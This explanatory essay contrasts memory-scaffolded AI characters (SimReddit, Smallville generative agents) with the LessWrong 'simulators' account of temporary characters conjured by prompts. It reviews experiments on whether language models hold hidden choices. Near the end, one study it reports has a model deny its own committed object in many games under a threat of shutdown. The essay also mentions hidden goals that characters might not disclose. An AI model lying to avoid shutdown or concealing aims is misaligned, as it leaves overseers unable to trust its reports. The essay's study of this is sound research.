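# Two accounts of AI characters: built by a memory architecture, or conjured by a prompt

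## How "simulacra" came to name AI characters twice in 2022

A large language model is a computer program that can write in the voice of almost anyone, such as a doctoral student, an internet troll or a polite assistant. Two groups have explained these characters in different ways. Some researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems for them, treat a lasting character as something engineers build. The engineers surround the model with software that stores the character's memories and plans and returns the relevant ones to the model at each step. The other group writes on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. These writers say that a text predictor produces a temporary character in response to a passage of text, and that the character can disappear when the scene changes.

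If an AI system's character shifts after weeks of running, the person running it might go through the stored memories or look at the exact text the model received just before the shift, depending on which account they accept. Someone worried about hidden goals, meaning aims that steer what a character does but that it does not disclose, would have the same two places to look. Confusingly, proponents of both accounts applied the word "simulacra" (singular "simulacrum", an image or imitation) to the output of language models in the late summer of 2022.

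### From the next word to a character

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Engineers call the pieces tokens; most are words or parts of words. The text so far is the context, and it includes everything the model has to work with when it produces its next output: instructions, earlier conversation, any stored records that other software has pasted in. Suppose that the whole context is this prompt:

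> Maya is a doctoral student. Asked how her paper was going, she said

To use made-up figures, the model might give "it" a probability of 30%, "that" 15%, "badly" 2%, and so on through tens of thousands of tokens. Separate code then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few dozen times produces Maya's answer. Each chosen word becomes part of the context for the next draw, so an early "badly" makes the rest of the answer more likely to be a complaint, and a second run from the same prompt can produce a cheerful Maya instead.

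The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The sampling code raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A token ten times as likely as its rival at T = 1 becomes about 27 times as likely at T = 0.7 and about 18 times as likely at T = 0.8, so text is more varied at 0.8 than at 0.7.

Maya's persona is the pattern of traits, knowledge, aims and manner that the text presents as one character. The prompt determines very little of it. Her tiredness, her supervisor and her turns of phrase come from regularities the model learned in training. Later sampling steps can take these details into account only because the words are now in the context.

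Developers first train a language model solely to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues documents rather than following requests. In January 2023, Scott Alexander showed on his blog Astral Codex Ten how a model from early 2022 bungled the direct command to write a poem about trees. He also retold the case of a user who got a poor answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. He read the first prompt as the start of a text about a question, and the second as the start of a text in which a very clever AI replies.

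Post-training, a later round of training, shapes a base model into the kind of assistant that most people have met. The conversation is still a document with parts for two speakers. In its plain-language account of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the user's request fills one speaker's turn and the model completes the other's, which belongs to a character named the Assistant. Post-training adjusts that character by promoting knowledgeable, helpful responses and suppressing harmful or useless ones. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say more generally that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first training, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them. ChatGPT did not yet exist in the summer of 2022, and the people who wrote about "simulacra" then had in mind models with no such fixed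 character.

### A forum full of people who do not exist

The HCI usage came first. On 8 August 2022, a team from Stanford University and Google Research posted *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022), a paper about a practical difficulty in designing online communities. According to the paper, a designer can test a new forum on a few friends, but trolling, spam and off-topic posts tend to appear only once a crowd has arrived. Opening an untested forum to the public exposes real people to this behavior. *Social Simulacra* proposes generating the crowd instead. The designer writes a short description of the community, and a language model fills it with plausible members and conversations, including nasty ones.

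In this paper, a social simulacrum is the whole populated community, and the people in it are "personas" or "generated users".

The team built SimReddit, a tool for designers of subreddits, the topic forums that make up Reddit. It ran on davinci, the base version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in June 2020. The designer supplied a goal for the community, some rules, and about ten example members, each with a name and a descriptive phrase, such as Yuna Kim, "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer".

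The tool first generates more members for the community. It lists the ten seed personas in a prompt, and because a base model continues whatever pattern it finds in the context, GPT-3 adds similar personas, up to a thousand by default. One designer listed diplomats, students and professors for a forum on international affairs, and GPT-3 added personas including Leo Yamamura, who was writing a doctorate on international economics, and Maddie Green, who taught at a state university.

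The next step is the prompt for an opening post, which has to include the persona, the goal and the rules. For a forum where people share their experiences of psychotherapy, the prompt describes Layla Li as a college student who wants to be a social worker and who shares comments that are not trolling and not against therapy. The forum's rules are therefore written as facts about Layla. A second paragraph states that she posted the following headline to an online forum and gives the forum's purpose. It then opens a tag in HTML, the markup that web pages use, with a label that marks a Reddit headline and repeats the rules. GPT-3's training data contained a lot of HTML, so a likely continuation is a headline followed by the closing tag, where the tool stops generating.

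The tool decides at random how long each thread runs and who replies. For each thread, it draws a reply probability from a bell curve centred on 0.65. After each post, it either adds another reply with that probability or ends the thread, and it cuts off any thread that runs past about eight replies. At exactly 0.65, a thread would average slightly under two replies, and only about 3% of threads would reach eight. Half the time a new persona writes the reply; otherwise someone already in the thread speaks again, though never the person who spoke last. The prompt for each reply contains the speaker's persona, the rules and the conversation so far. GPT-3 accepted only about 8,000 characters, so the tool dropped the oldest posts from long threads.

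Two more features reuse this mechanism. The first lets the designer pick a message and decide who answers it. If the designer chooses a troll, the tool swaps in a line describing the person as someone who shares trolling comments. The second regenerates a thread or a whole community, at a temperature of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7, so that the designer can see several possible outcomes.

The paper's examples show how much a SimReddit member depends on the surrounding text. When the forum's goal is art, Jane Emerson, a fan of the street artist Banksy, gushes about an original she has just spotted in London. When the goal changes to social commentary and politics, she explains that Banksy provokes debate in a climate of fear. A member whose persona is "a bully and a troll" calls the impressionists melancholic idiots, but after the designer adds the rule "be kind", he says only that he doesn't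 like them much and can see why others might. Park and colleagues treat the rules as nudges and accept that some bad behaviour will persist, since the designer needs to see it.

### Could anyone tell the difference?

To test realism, the team took 50 subreddits created on or after GPT-3's release date, so the model's output could not be copied from its training data, and regenerated each one from its stated goal and rules. Participants tried to pick out the real conversation from a pair containing one real and one synthetic conversation, twice for each subreddit. With SimReddit's conversations, they chose wrongly in 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

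Other participants judged conversations written by paid crowdworkers from the same goals and rules, with an error rate of 32%. The generated threads were harder to detect than the human imitations, but this difference deserves limited weight because the team had randomly assigned the crowdworkers to communities they didn't belong to, and real members would presumably have written better fakes. Fifty people judged each version, 200 in all.

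The team also ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see what it contributed. Without personas, the error rate fell to 34%. Without the community's goal and rules, it fell to 21%. Describing the community therefore did more for plausibility than describing its members, probably because the threads were short, with at most five responses in the real ones. Readers notice an off-topic post immediately but have little chance to catch a character contradicting herself. The 41% error rate is good evidence that a prompt can produce a convincing short conversation, but almost no evidence on whether any single character would stay consistent for a week.

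Some of GPT-3's output was recognizably machine-generated. One generated member opened a discussion by wondering how an article had got onto her Facebook page and concluding that someone had drugged her. The base model also predated the pandemic, and when the team asked it what COVID-19 was, it answered "19th Amendment to the Constitution of the Federated States of Brazil".

A second study tested whether SimReddit was useful to designers. Sixteen people with experience of designing or moderating online spaces each drafted a design for a subreddit they wished existed, read SimReddit's version of it, revised the design and read the result. Fifteen changed their designs. One had planned a listings page for events in Pittsburgh and found generated members looking for sightseeing companions, a use the designer had not thought of and rather liked. Another, designing the international affairs forum,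 saw an inflammatory post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realised that a rule against misinformation would not keep out organised trolls. A third tested a warning on a generated troll, got three different replies ranging from an apology to a sneer, and decided that the sneer would lead to a permanent ban.

Fourteen of the participants called the conversations generally realistic, but fifteen pointed to things that real people would be unlikely to write. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that a generated forum helps more than a checklist of familiar problems would. Park and colleagues suspect that it does, because a concrete insult jogs the memory better than a category. The method is meant to help designers think of rules they had missed, and Park and colleagues stress that it does not forecast what a community will do.

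### The same word on LessWrong

On 2 September 2022, twenty-five days after the HCI paper appeared, a pseudonymous writer called janus published the essay "Simulators" on LessWrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, writers on AI safety had earlier imagined powerful AI as an agent pursuing a built-in goal, a genie carrying out orders, or an oracle answering questions, and had argued for years about which would be safest. In the essay, janus held that GPT, the family of models that includes GPT-3, continues text and is none of these, though the text may happen to contain any of the three.

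janus calls the model, together with repeated sampling, a simulator, and calls the things that appear in the text simulacra. In Alexander's example, a model plays a friendly character who claims to like the user, but it could as easily play Darth Vader promising to destroy him. Neither attitude belongs to the model. janus used the two words to stop people from confusing the model with its characters. Anyone who asked whether GPT was an agent, or whether it knew some fact, could get contradictory answers, because a question about the model sounds just like a question about one of its characters. janus wanted to clear this up before much stronger text predictors arrived, because a safety argument about the wrong object would be useless.

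The new term was broader than the HCI one. For janus, a character is a simulacrum, but so are a pair of characters, the room they sit in and the whole scene. A SimReddit community would count as a simulacrum under both definitions. A troll in that community would count only under janus's, because the 2022 HCI paper uses the word for the place and treats the troll as one of its inhabitants.

janus later added a line to the essay to the effect that *Social Simulacra* was the first published work janus had seen that discusses GPT in the simulator ontology, that is, with this division between a simulator and what it simulates. The remark is fair. The HCI team had started from the observation that GPT-3's training data already held every variety of online behaviour and that a suitable prompt could bring out the variety one wanted, which is close to the forum's idea in working clothes.

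However, the added line does not settle where the forum's vocabulary came from. According to janus, the word "simulator" came to mind over many hours of generating text with GPT. The essay also quotes *Simulacra and Simulation* by the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, which had long before made "simulacra" a familiar word in cultural theory. The HCI paper's references do not include Baudrillard. Nothing on record shows that either group took the term from the other, and the facts would be explained equally well if each had borrowed an existing word independently.

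### Stateless personas

The HCI characters did not have memory at first. SimReddit's members are prompt-conditioned characters, so the text in the context specifies them completely and they have no memory outside it. If Layla Li appears in a second thread, the tool pastes in the same sentence about social work, and GPT-3 has no record of what she posted in the first. For several months, the two communities used the name "simulacra" for the same sort of character, which HCI researchers treated as a design material and the other community treated as a puzzle about what GPT is.

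The change came with *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), from a team that overlapped heavily with the first. The paper describes the members of the earlier mock forums as "stateless personas", which carry nothing over from one use to the next. A prompt is enough to generate a troll's response to a given post, but a believable character who lives through many days needs to draw on more past experience than the models of the time could take in at once. So the team added software that records what happens to a character, draws conclusions from the record and makes plans. Such a character is architecture-scaffolded, meaning that the software around the model maintains it by storing, selecting and rewriting its memories. In the paper's subtitle, *Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior*, "simulacra" no longer refers to a mock forum and now covers the conduct of individuals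 as well as groups.

The distinction between the two kinds of character is still in use. *MemoryForge* (2026) contrasts its own method, which writes a lifelong autobiographical memory for a character who has never existed, with methods that place a fixed description in the context. But that memory grows out of a brief persona description, so even an elaborate memory store can begin as a few lines of prompt. The prompt's wording still matters when a character has a memory store. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a teaching text from October 2026, has students build characters on the 2023 design, which it calls widely adopted, and warns them that one word in a personality description can fundamentally alter how a character acts, plans and reflects. This is expected because a stored memory can affect the next word only if the software puts it into the context, where it is text like any other.

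Park and colleagues were offering a design, while janus was making a claim about what kind of thing GPT is. The design's goal was believability, a term with a history in animation and video games, where it means an illusion of life that an audience will accept. A footnote explains that it is shorthand to write that a character goes to a café or plans a party. Park and colleagues liken the characters to animated Disney figures and add that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency". The HCI paper does claim that characters with memory will stay coherent for longer than characters without it, but it was never meant as a theory of concealed aims. One can still derive predictions from the design, for instance that an intact memory store should keep a character consistent, or that a hidden goal should leave traces among the saved plans. These are other people's inferences, and if one fails,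 that counts against the inference before it counts against Park and colleagues.

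## The argument that characters are temporary products of a predictor

janus's claim about GPT starts from how a base model learns. The training software feeds the model a stretch of real text and checks what probability it gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that probability higher. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability. Suppose that in some kind of context people write "well" 70% of the time and "badly" 30%. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives 99% to "well" and 1% to "badly" averages 1.39, because it does terribly whenever "badly" turns up. The best score goes to the model that matches the data, uncertainty included.

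The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, or on what happens after somebody reads it. During this training, real documents supply every context and the model's own continuations are never graded, so it cannot influence what it must predict next. By contrast, reinforcement learning trains a program on a score for results. When a program learns to win games this way, its score depends on the consequences of its moves, so training pushes it towards pursuing that score. janus expected prediction to push a model towards accuracy about every sort of writer, and towards no goal of its own. In the essay, this argument depends on the trained network really doing what its objective rewards, or being "inner-aligned" in the forum's jargon. A low penalty on the training text does not prove that the network meets this condition.

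The next premise separates a rule from the things that evolve under it. When one of two students fails an exam, we attribute the failure to that student, not to the laws of physics that govern both students' brains. janus compares the model to the laws and the characters to the students. The model is a rule for turning a text into a slightly longer text, and a character is a pattern that the rule carries forward. A poor test result is therefore evidence about the character that one prompt produced. janus thought this explained why people kept finding abilities in GPT-3 that earlier tests had missed.

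The comparison with physics fails in one respect, because a model's weights contain nearly everything that its characters know, whereas the laws of physics do not contain what people know. janus conceded that the rule and the things it governs play different roles in the two cases, and left the matter for a later essay. This is a large concession, because if the weights can hold facts that every character draws on, they might also hold habits that every character shares.

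janus then proposed the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. Forum writers already had an orthogonality thesis, according to which any level of intelligence can go with any goal. janus added the assumption that one can predict an agent without sharing its aims. It follows that a model trained to predict can produce characters with any objective, who pursue it with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. There is no lower limit, so a strong model can write a fool. It can also write a blackmailer and the detective who catches him, in the same scene.

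Some people on the forum preferred to describe GPT as an agent that only wants to play roles. janus replied that an agent that wanted to predict well would have reasons to make text more predictable, improve itself and avoid being shut down. Training on fixed documents rewards none of these behaviors. The idea that an agent is playing the roles is an additional hypothesis, and janus had seen no evidence for it.

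The premises imply that agents in the text are "ephemeral". A character lasts for as long as the text makes its continuation likely, and training has given the network no tendency to prolong it beyond that. The network will write the blunder that ruins a villain's plan as readily as it writes the plan. janus thought such characters could still do harm, since they can plan and persuade while they last.

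### A sum over possible characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) brought the argument to an academic audience in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They first compare a chatbot to an actor playing a part, but find a performer in improvised theatre a closer match, because an actor has studied the character beforehand. They write that at each moment the chatbot maintains a "superposition of simulacra", meaning a distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far.

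They give no equation for this, but elementary probability supplies one:

P(next token | context) = Σ P(c | context) × P(next token | c, context)

The sum runs over every possible character c. Each term is the probability that c would produce the token, multiplied by the probability of c given the context.

Maya, the doctoral student, had a 2% chance of beginning her answer about her paper with "badly". Suppose the prompt leaves a 20% chance that she is gloomy and an 80% chance that she is cheerful. A gloomy Maya would start with "badly" 9% of the time and a cheerful one 0.25% of the time, which gives the same 2% overall (0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.02). The gloomy Maya accounts for 0.018 of that 0.02, so if the predictor samples "badly", that one word raises the probability that she is gloomy from 20% to 90%.

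The equation describes the model's behaviour. It holds for any probabilities and any set of categories that c might range over, so it cannot show that the network stores a list of characters with a weight for each. Shanahan and colleagues say they take no position on whether anything inside the model represents the characters. The equation is useful because it predicts that when the context leaves several characters open, sampling repeatedly from the same point should produce several of them.

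### Twenty questions

A guessing game illustrates the argument. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and then asks yes-or-no questions. Suppose four objects are possible at the start: a cat, a dog, an eagle and a car. The user asks whether the object is alive, and the chatbot answers yes, which rules out the car. The user then asks whether it can fly, and the chatbot answers no, which rules out the eagle and leaves the cat and the dog.

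The user gives up and asks for the answer, and the chatbot names the dog. Many chat programs have a button that discards the last reply and generates another from the same conversation. If the user presses it, the chatbot may well name the cat, because nothing earlier in the conversation distinguishes the two animals. If they are equally probable, two reveals will differ half the time, whereas a person who had thought of a dog would name the dog every time.

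People can play this way too. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game and likens it to the "surprise version" described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which nobody chooses an object beforehand and the answers gradually create one.

Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that the shortcoming is easy to correct. The chatbot could record the object in a monologue hidden from the user, or put it into the visible conversation in code. With a private note in the context that the object is a dog, the probability of "cat" falls to almost nothing, and the button produces the dog again and again. The object is meant to stand for a role. A hidden note that Maya resents her supervisor would settle that part of her character in the same way, and the memory store of an architecture-scaffolded character includes many such notes.

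### Do models keep a choice they have not written down?

There is a logical argument that a language model cannot secretly settle on an answer in a guessing game, though it proves less than it seems to. An ordinary language model computes everything from its weights and the tokens so far, and chance enters only when the sampling code picks a token. Software that runs these models saves intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the same tokens always give the same saved results. So if two games have identical transcripts, the model is in the same state in both and cannot have a dog in mind in one and a cat in the other.

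Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned this into a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Two secrets can both fit the transcript but require different answers to the same question. An agent that sees only the transcript gives its possible replies the same probabilities whichever secret was chosen, and those probabilities cannot be right for both.

However, a model that chose a dog in every game would pass without any note, because its weights and the transcript would be enough to produce correct answers. The proof rules out only a fresh choice that varies between identical transcripts, so experiments are needed to show whether models make the same choice every time.

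In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 models keep a chosen number in mind. Their script told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then inserted a reply on the model's behalf saying it had done so. In separate runs, they asked whether the number was each of the ten possibilities, 200 times per question. If a player has one number in mind and answers honestly, the chances of a "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. For seven of the models the total was zero, because they answered no to everything. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.085, but its total was 2.18 with numbers up to 3 and 0.08 with numbers up to 20.

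GPT-4o said yes mostly to seven. At a temperature of 0.1, it accepted seven in 89.5% of runs and the total was 0.985, close to the result for a player who always picks seven. The proof allows for a firm favourite like this. The preference comes from the model's weights, not from a choice made for the game. People also pick seven too often, so a good predictor of human text should have the same preference.

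Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used a guessing game to study personas, treating the secret choice as a stand-in for a persona's unstated goal. The team told one model to choose one of ten candidates secretly, and a second model questioned it. After each turn, the team copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model which candidate it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and on 23% when they were things such as animals. Almost every conversation with every model contained at least one change. Yet a judging model found no contradictions among GPT-4o's public answers. Superposition predicts this combination of a changing selection and consistent public answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's public answers were less consistent, with contradictions in 81% of its number games.

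Luo and colleagues call the changes "drift", which implies that the model started with a target and moved away from it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, disputes this with tests on two recent open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state. When later asked for the choice, the models spread their answers across the ten options. In a comparison condition, the context stated the secret option, and the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Repeated questioning produced the same apparent drift as before when the context stated no secret, but almost none when it did.

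Shkolnikov also had the sampling code pick an option and added the pick to the conversation. The models stuck to it in about 99% of continuations. So these models can keep a secret once it exists as text, but a later report of a secret is no evidence that it existed earlier. Each of the changing answers is therefore closer to a first choice, made when somebody asks, and I would not call the changes drift.

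Written notes also helped models hosting Hangman stick to one secret word. Baldelli and colleagues had four open-weight models host the game, 50 times in each condition, and after four turns split the conversation into copies. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. In each of the others, they asked about a different one of five words that fit the clues, including the word the model had revealed in the first copy. To pass, a model had to confirm its own word and reject the other four. With only the public conversation, the models passed in 2% to 12% of games. When the software kept a short private note and had the model rewrite it every turn, they passed in 76% to 100%. The note helped less when the models played patients with a hidden illness, and one model passed only 18% of the time even with it.

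Four off-the-shelf memory systems did no better at Hangman than having no memory, with pass rates of 0% to 14%. They save and retrieve only what the conversation contains, so they could not store a secret word that never appeared in it. A memory store therefore keeps a choice fixed only if something saves the choice to it.

Contradictions are weaker evidence than reveals that change, because a player can know the object and still answer badly. In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others by weight, length and similar properties. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When they told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5%, so most of the failures must have had a cause other than a missing object.

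Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. In each game, ChatGPT said it had picked a five-digit number, then scored each guess by how many digits were right and how many of those were in the right place. It contradicted itself in every game, at some point between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left only one possible number, 73685, but when the experimenters guessed it, ChatGPT scored it as having two correct digits. At the end of four games, it named a number that did not fit its own answers, and at the end of the other, it said it had forgotten the number. The experimenters played no comparison game in which the number was written down, so poor scoring may explain part of these results.

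A perfect improviser would have done much better than ChatGPT Voice. In simulations by Kocakir and Ugurdag, a host that had no number but always gave answers consistent with its earlier ones lasted an average of 5.92 guesses. An honest host with a number had the same average, so a player could never tell the two apart from the results. ChatGPT Voice behaved more like a host that takes its earlier answers into account on about 30% of turns, although five games allow only a rough estimate. The claim that a chatbot's answers will fit everything it has already said is an idealisation, and chatbots sometimes fall well short of it.

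Some newer systems can store a hidden choice. Reasoning models write private working before they reply, and while many services discard it after each turn, newer Claude models keep it by default. Whether a chatbot can commit to an object thus depends on the product as well as the model. Even after a written commitment, the character can still deny its object. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) made models state their chosen object in a separate field of every reply, then asked about each candidate in parallel copies of the game. Qwen-3-235B denied every candidate in 42% of games under a threat of shutdown, and in none without a threat.

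Two studies of model internals fit the same order of events. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two conflicting documents and looked for an internal signal that predicted which one the answer would follow. In a Qwen model, the signal was almost perfect just before the answer appeared, but much weaker at the end of the prompt. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, used 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions and 22 models to study what happens after an answer is written. The written answer leaves a trace in the network's activity that shifts the next answer about the same subject, and removing one component of that trace eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model.

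### Predictors, imitators and simulators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, argued that a model trained on human text can be cleverer than the humans who wrote it, even though describing the model as an imitator suggests otherwise. A web page might list 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. Its writer multiplied the two primes and put the product first, but a model reading from left to right has to factorise 8,633 to predict what comes next, and for large numbers that is vastly harder than multiplying. Prediction requires the factors of this particular number, whereas imitation would require only a correct line of the same kind.

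janus's premises survive this. The prediction orthogonality thesis puts the ceiling at the model's power, and the essay denied that the people in the training data set a limit. Yudkowsky's example does rule out a tempting picture of how prediction works, in which the network runs through the writer's thoughts in their original order. The writer began with 89 and 97.

A later review on LessWrong pressed that point and called the essay's core thesis wrong. The reviewer defined a simulator as something that predicts a system by stepping a model of it forward in time, and saw little reason to think that GPT does this with a human mind. Actors do thinking that their characters would not, such as reading up on the period or solving a problem as themselves and then fitting the solution to the part. A network could likewise produce a character's next line in many ways. The reviewer had also seen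 readers of the essay predict that language models would never beat humans at certain tasks, which the models have since done, and that larger models would only copy their data more faithfully and so pose no danger.

Defenders answered that the reviewer had misidentified the simulation. In their view, the text moves forward in time, one token per step, and GPT is the rule for taking each step. How the network computes the step is a separate question. One commenter compared two kinds of weather forecasting. Government forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate the physics of each, which the commenter called emulation. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from past weather how weather tends to develop, and it skips most of the physics. The commenter used "simulation" only for this second approach and argued that GPT predicts text the way GraphCast predicts weather, without emulating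 the world that produced the text. The misunderstanding was predictable, since most people would call the cell-by-cell forecast a simulation too. Another defender suggested saying that GPT currently *produces* simulations.

The reviewer then asked what use the word "simulator" still had, since AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, also steps a game forward, and calling it a simulator explains little. A defender replied that AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, would play whatever move it rates as strongest rather than continue like Carlsen. A base model continues like whoever seems to have been writing, so one can forecast its output by working out what sort of source probably produced the context and what that source would write next. The reviewer objected that this only restates the training task. It does, and the method works as well as it does for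 base models because they were trained on that task.

The defence succeeds by making no claim about the inside of the network, so the essay cannot show that the network has no lasting tendencies of its own. Suppose the weights made every character slightly prone to flattery. The text would still evolve token by token under a fixed rule, and characters would still come and go with their scenes, but the tendency to flatter would persist from one character to the next.

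### Which premises survive post-training

The premise about the training objective applies only to base models. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers that the model has written. Because this training rewards results, the reason for expecting no pressure towards goals no longer holds. The prediction orthogonality thesis no longer applies either, since it concerns a model whose objective is prediction, and a trained assistant may refuse to produce some characters or produce them badly. janus left open how such training would change a simulator. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their discussion to base models. One of the essay's defenders did the same in the review debate, and the reviewer replied that hardly anyone uses base models any more.

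The distinction between the rule and the text, the sum over characters, and the point about unwritten choices all still hold for any model that writes one token at a time, which is why the experiments above could observe the last of these in commercial assistants. But post-training can concentrate nearly all the probability on one character, the Assistant, in nearly every context, as the persona selection model suggests. If it does, each conversation's Assistant still ends when its text ends, but the next conversation begins with much the same one.

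## How generative agents build a lasting character, and tests of the parts

Post-training makes a character outlast one conversation by changing the model's weights. In 2023, Park and colleagues instead kept a written record of each character outside the model, without changing the weights. Their system, generative agents, ran 25 characters in Smallville, a small simulated town that resembles the video game *The Sims*. All 25 used the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT then available to programmers for use in their own software. It could take in about 3,000 words at once, so the software had to select which text to give it.

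### One character's day

Eddy Lin is a 19-year-old music student who lives in Smallville with his parents. The research team wrote a single paragraph to create him, as they did for everyone else in the town. The paragraph for his father, John, has ten statements, including that he runs the pharmacy and loves to help people, has known the old couple next door for a few years, and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom. The software splits the text at its semicolons and saves each piece as a memory.

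These seeds are the first entries in the memory stream, a time-stamped list, in plain English, of everything the character has observed, concluded and planned. As the game runs, its server reports the people and objects within a set distance of Eddy, and the software adds them to his stream as observations. Most observations are dull, and the paper's examples from a coffee shop include a worker setting out pastries and an empty refrigerator. To separate these from the memories that matter, the software prompts the model to rate each new memory's poignancy from 1, for something like brushing teeth, to 10, for something like a break-up. The model rated tidying a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8.

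The ratings also determine when a character reflects. A reflection is a general conclusion that the model draws from stored memories, which the software then saves as a new memory. The software adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150, which would take 19 events rated 8 or 76 events rated 2. In practice, characters reflected two or three times a day.

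The paper illustrates reflection with Klaus Mueller, a sociology student. The software gives the model the latest 100 entries in his stream and prompts it for the three most salient questions those entries could answer. One question was what Klaus is passionate about. The software then retrieves memories that bear on each question, numbers them, and prompts the model for five insights, along with the numbers of the supporting statements. One insight, which cited four statements, was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The software adds this insight to the stream with pointers to its evidence, and later reflections can build on it. When a user asked Klaus to name the one person he would spend an hour with, the version without reflections chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew, while the version with reflections chose Maria, who shares his interest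 in research.

Eddy's day starts with a plan. The prompt contains his name, age and traits (friendly, outgoing, hospitable), a few sentences about his composition project, and a summary of the previous day. It ends with a line introducing Eddy's plan for today in broad strokes, followed by "1)", much as SimReddit's prompts ended inside an unfinished web page. The model completes the list with five to eight items, one of which is composing from 1 pm to 5 pm. Further prompts break that item into hour-long chunks and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, including a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. The software adds this detail only for the near future, because plans often change. It saves the plans in the memory stream too.

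Planning keeps agents from needlessly repeating actions, which can happen when the model chooses each action separately. Given Klaus's background and the time of day, the model sent him to lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 pm. Lunch was a reasonable guess each time, and nothing in the prompt showed that he had already eaten.

When it is time for Eddy's walk, the software lists the places he knows and prompts the model to choose one. The model picks the family's house and then, in response to a further prompt, the garden. At 4:56 pm John, home early from work, sees him there. The software retrieves John's memories of Eddy, has the model summarise them, and prompts it to decide whether John should react. The model suggests that John ask Eddy about his composition. The software then has the model rewrite John's plan from that moment on and generate his opening line. The software treats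 that line as an event in Eddy's day, so it retrieves what Eddy remembers about his father, adds the line, and prompts the model for Eddy's response. Eddy replies that the piece is going well and that walking in the garden gives him inspiration. The exchange is added to both characters' memory streams, where it can influence what they do the next day.

### How the software picks memories

Nearly every step above depends on retrieval. Park and colleagues first tried summarising everything that Isabella, who works at the café, had experienced. When they asked what she was passionate about, she talked blandly about collaboration and keeping the café clean. When they retrieved a selection of relevant memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

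The software makes its selection by giving each memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is the rating from 1 to 10. For relevance, a language model turns the memory and the current query into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, so the software measures relevance as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It then rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value among the candidate memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each quantity can have a different weight, but the team set all the weights to 1.

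Suppose Eddy's stream holds only three memories and somebody asks about his composition. Memory A is that his teacher praised the opening bars (last retrieved 24 hours ago, importance 8, relevance 0.8). Memory B is that he ate a granola bar (last retrieved 1 hour ago, importance 2, relevance 0.3). Memory C is that he promised a friend a song (last retrieved 48 hours ago, importance 6, relevance 0.6).

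| Memory | 0.995^h | Recency, rescaled | Importance, rescaled | Relevance, rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the teacher's praise | 0.887 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.48 |
| B: the granola bar | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C: the promised song | 0.786 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.27 |

The recency of A, for example, is (0.887 − 0.786) / (0.995 − 0.786), or 0.48. The software adds memories to the prompt in ranked order until the prompt is full. If there is room for two memories, the prompt includes the praise and the promise but not the granola bar.

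A different question changes the selection. If somebody asks what Eddy has just been doing, the relevance of the three memories might be 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The granola bar then scores 2.00, the praise 1.48 and the promise 0.81. Eddy's stored memories are the same, but the promise is no longer in the text the model uses to write him.

With a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, recency takes about 138 hours, nearly six days, to fall by half. Over a two-day run it falls only from 1 to about 0.79, but the rescaling stretches that difference across the whole range from 0 to 1. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency to 1, so a memory that came up this morning is more likely to come up again this afternoon. A subject can therefore become a lasting part of a character's life partly because it has already come up.

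### What carries over between calls

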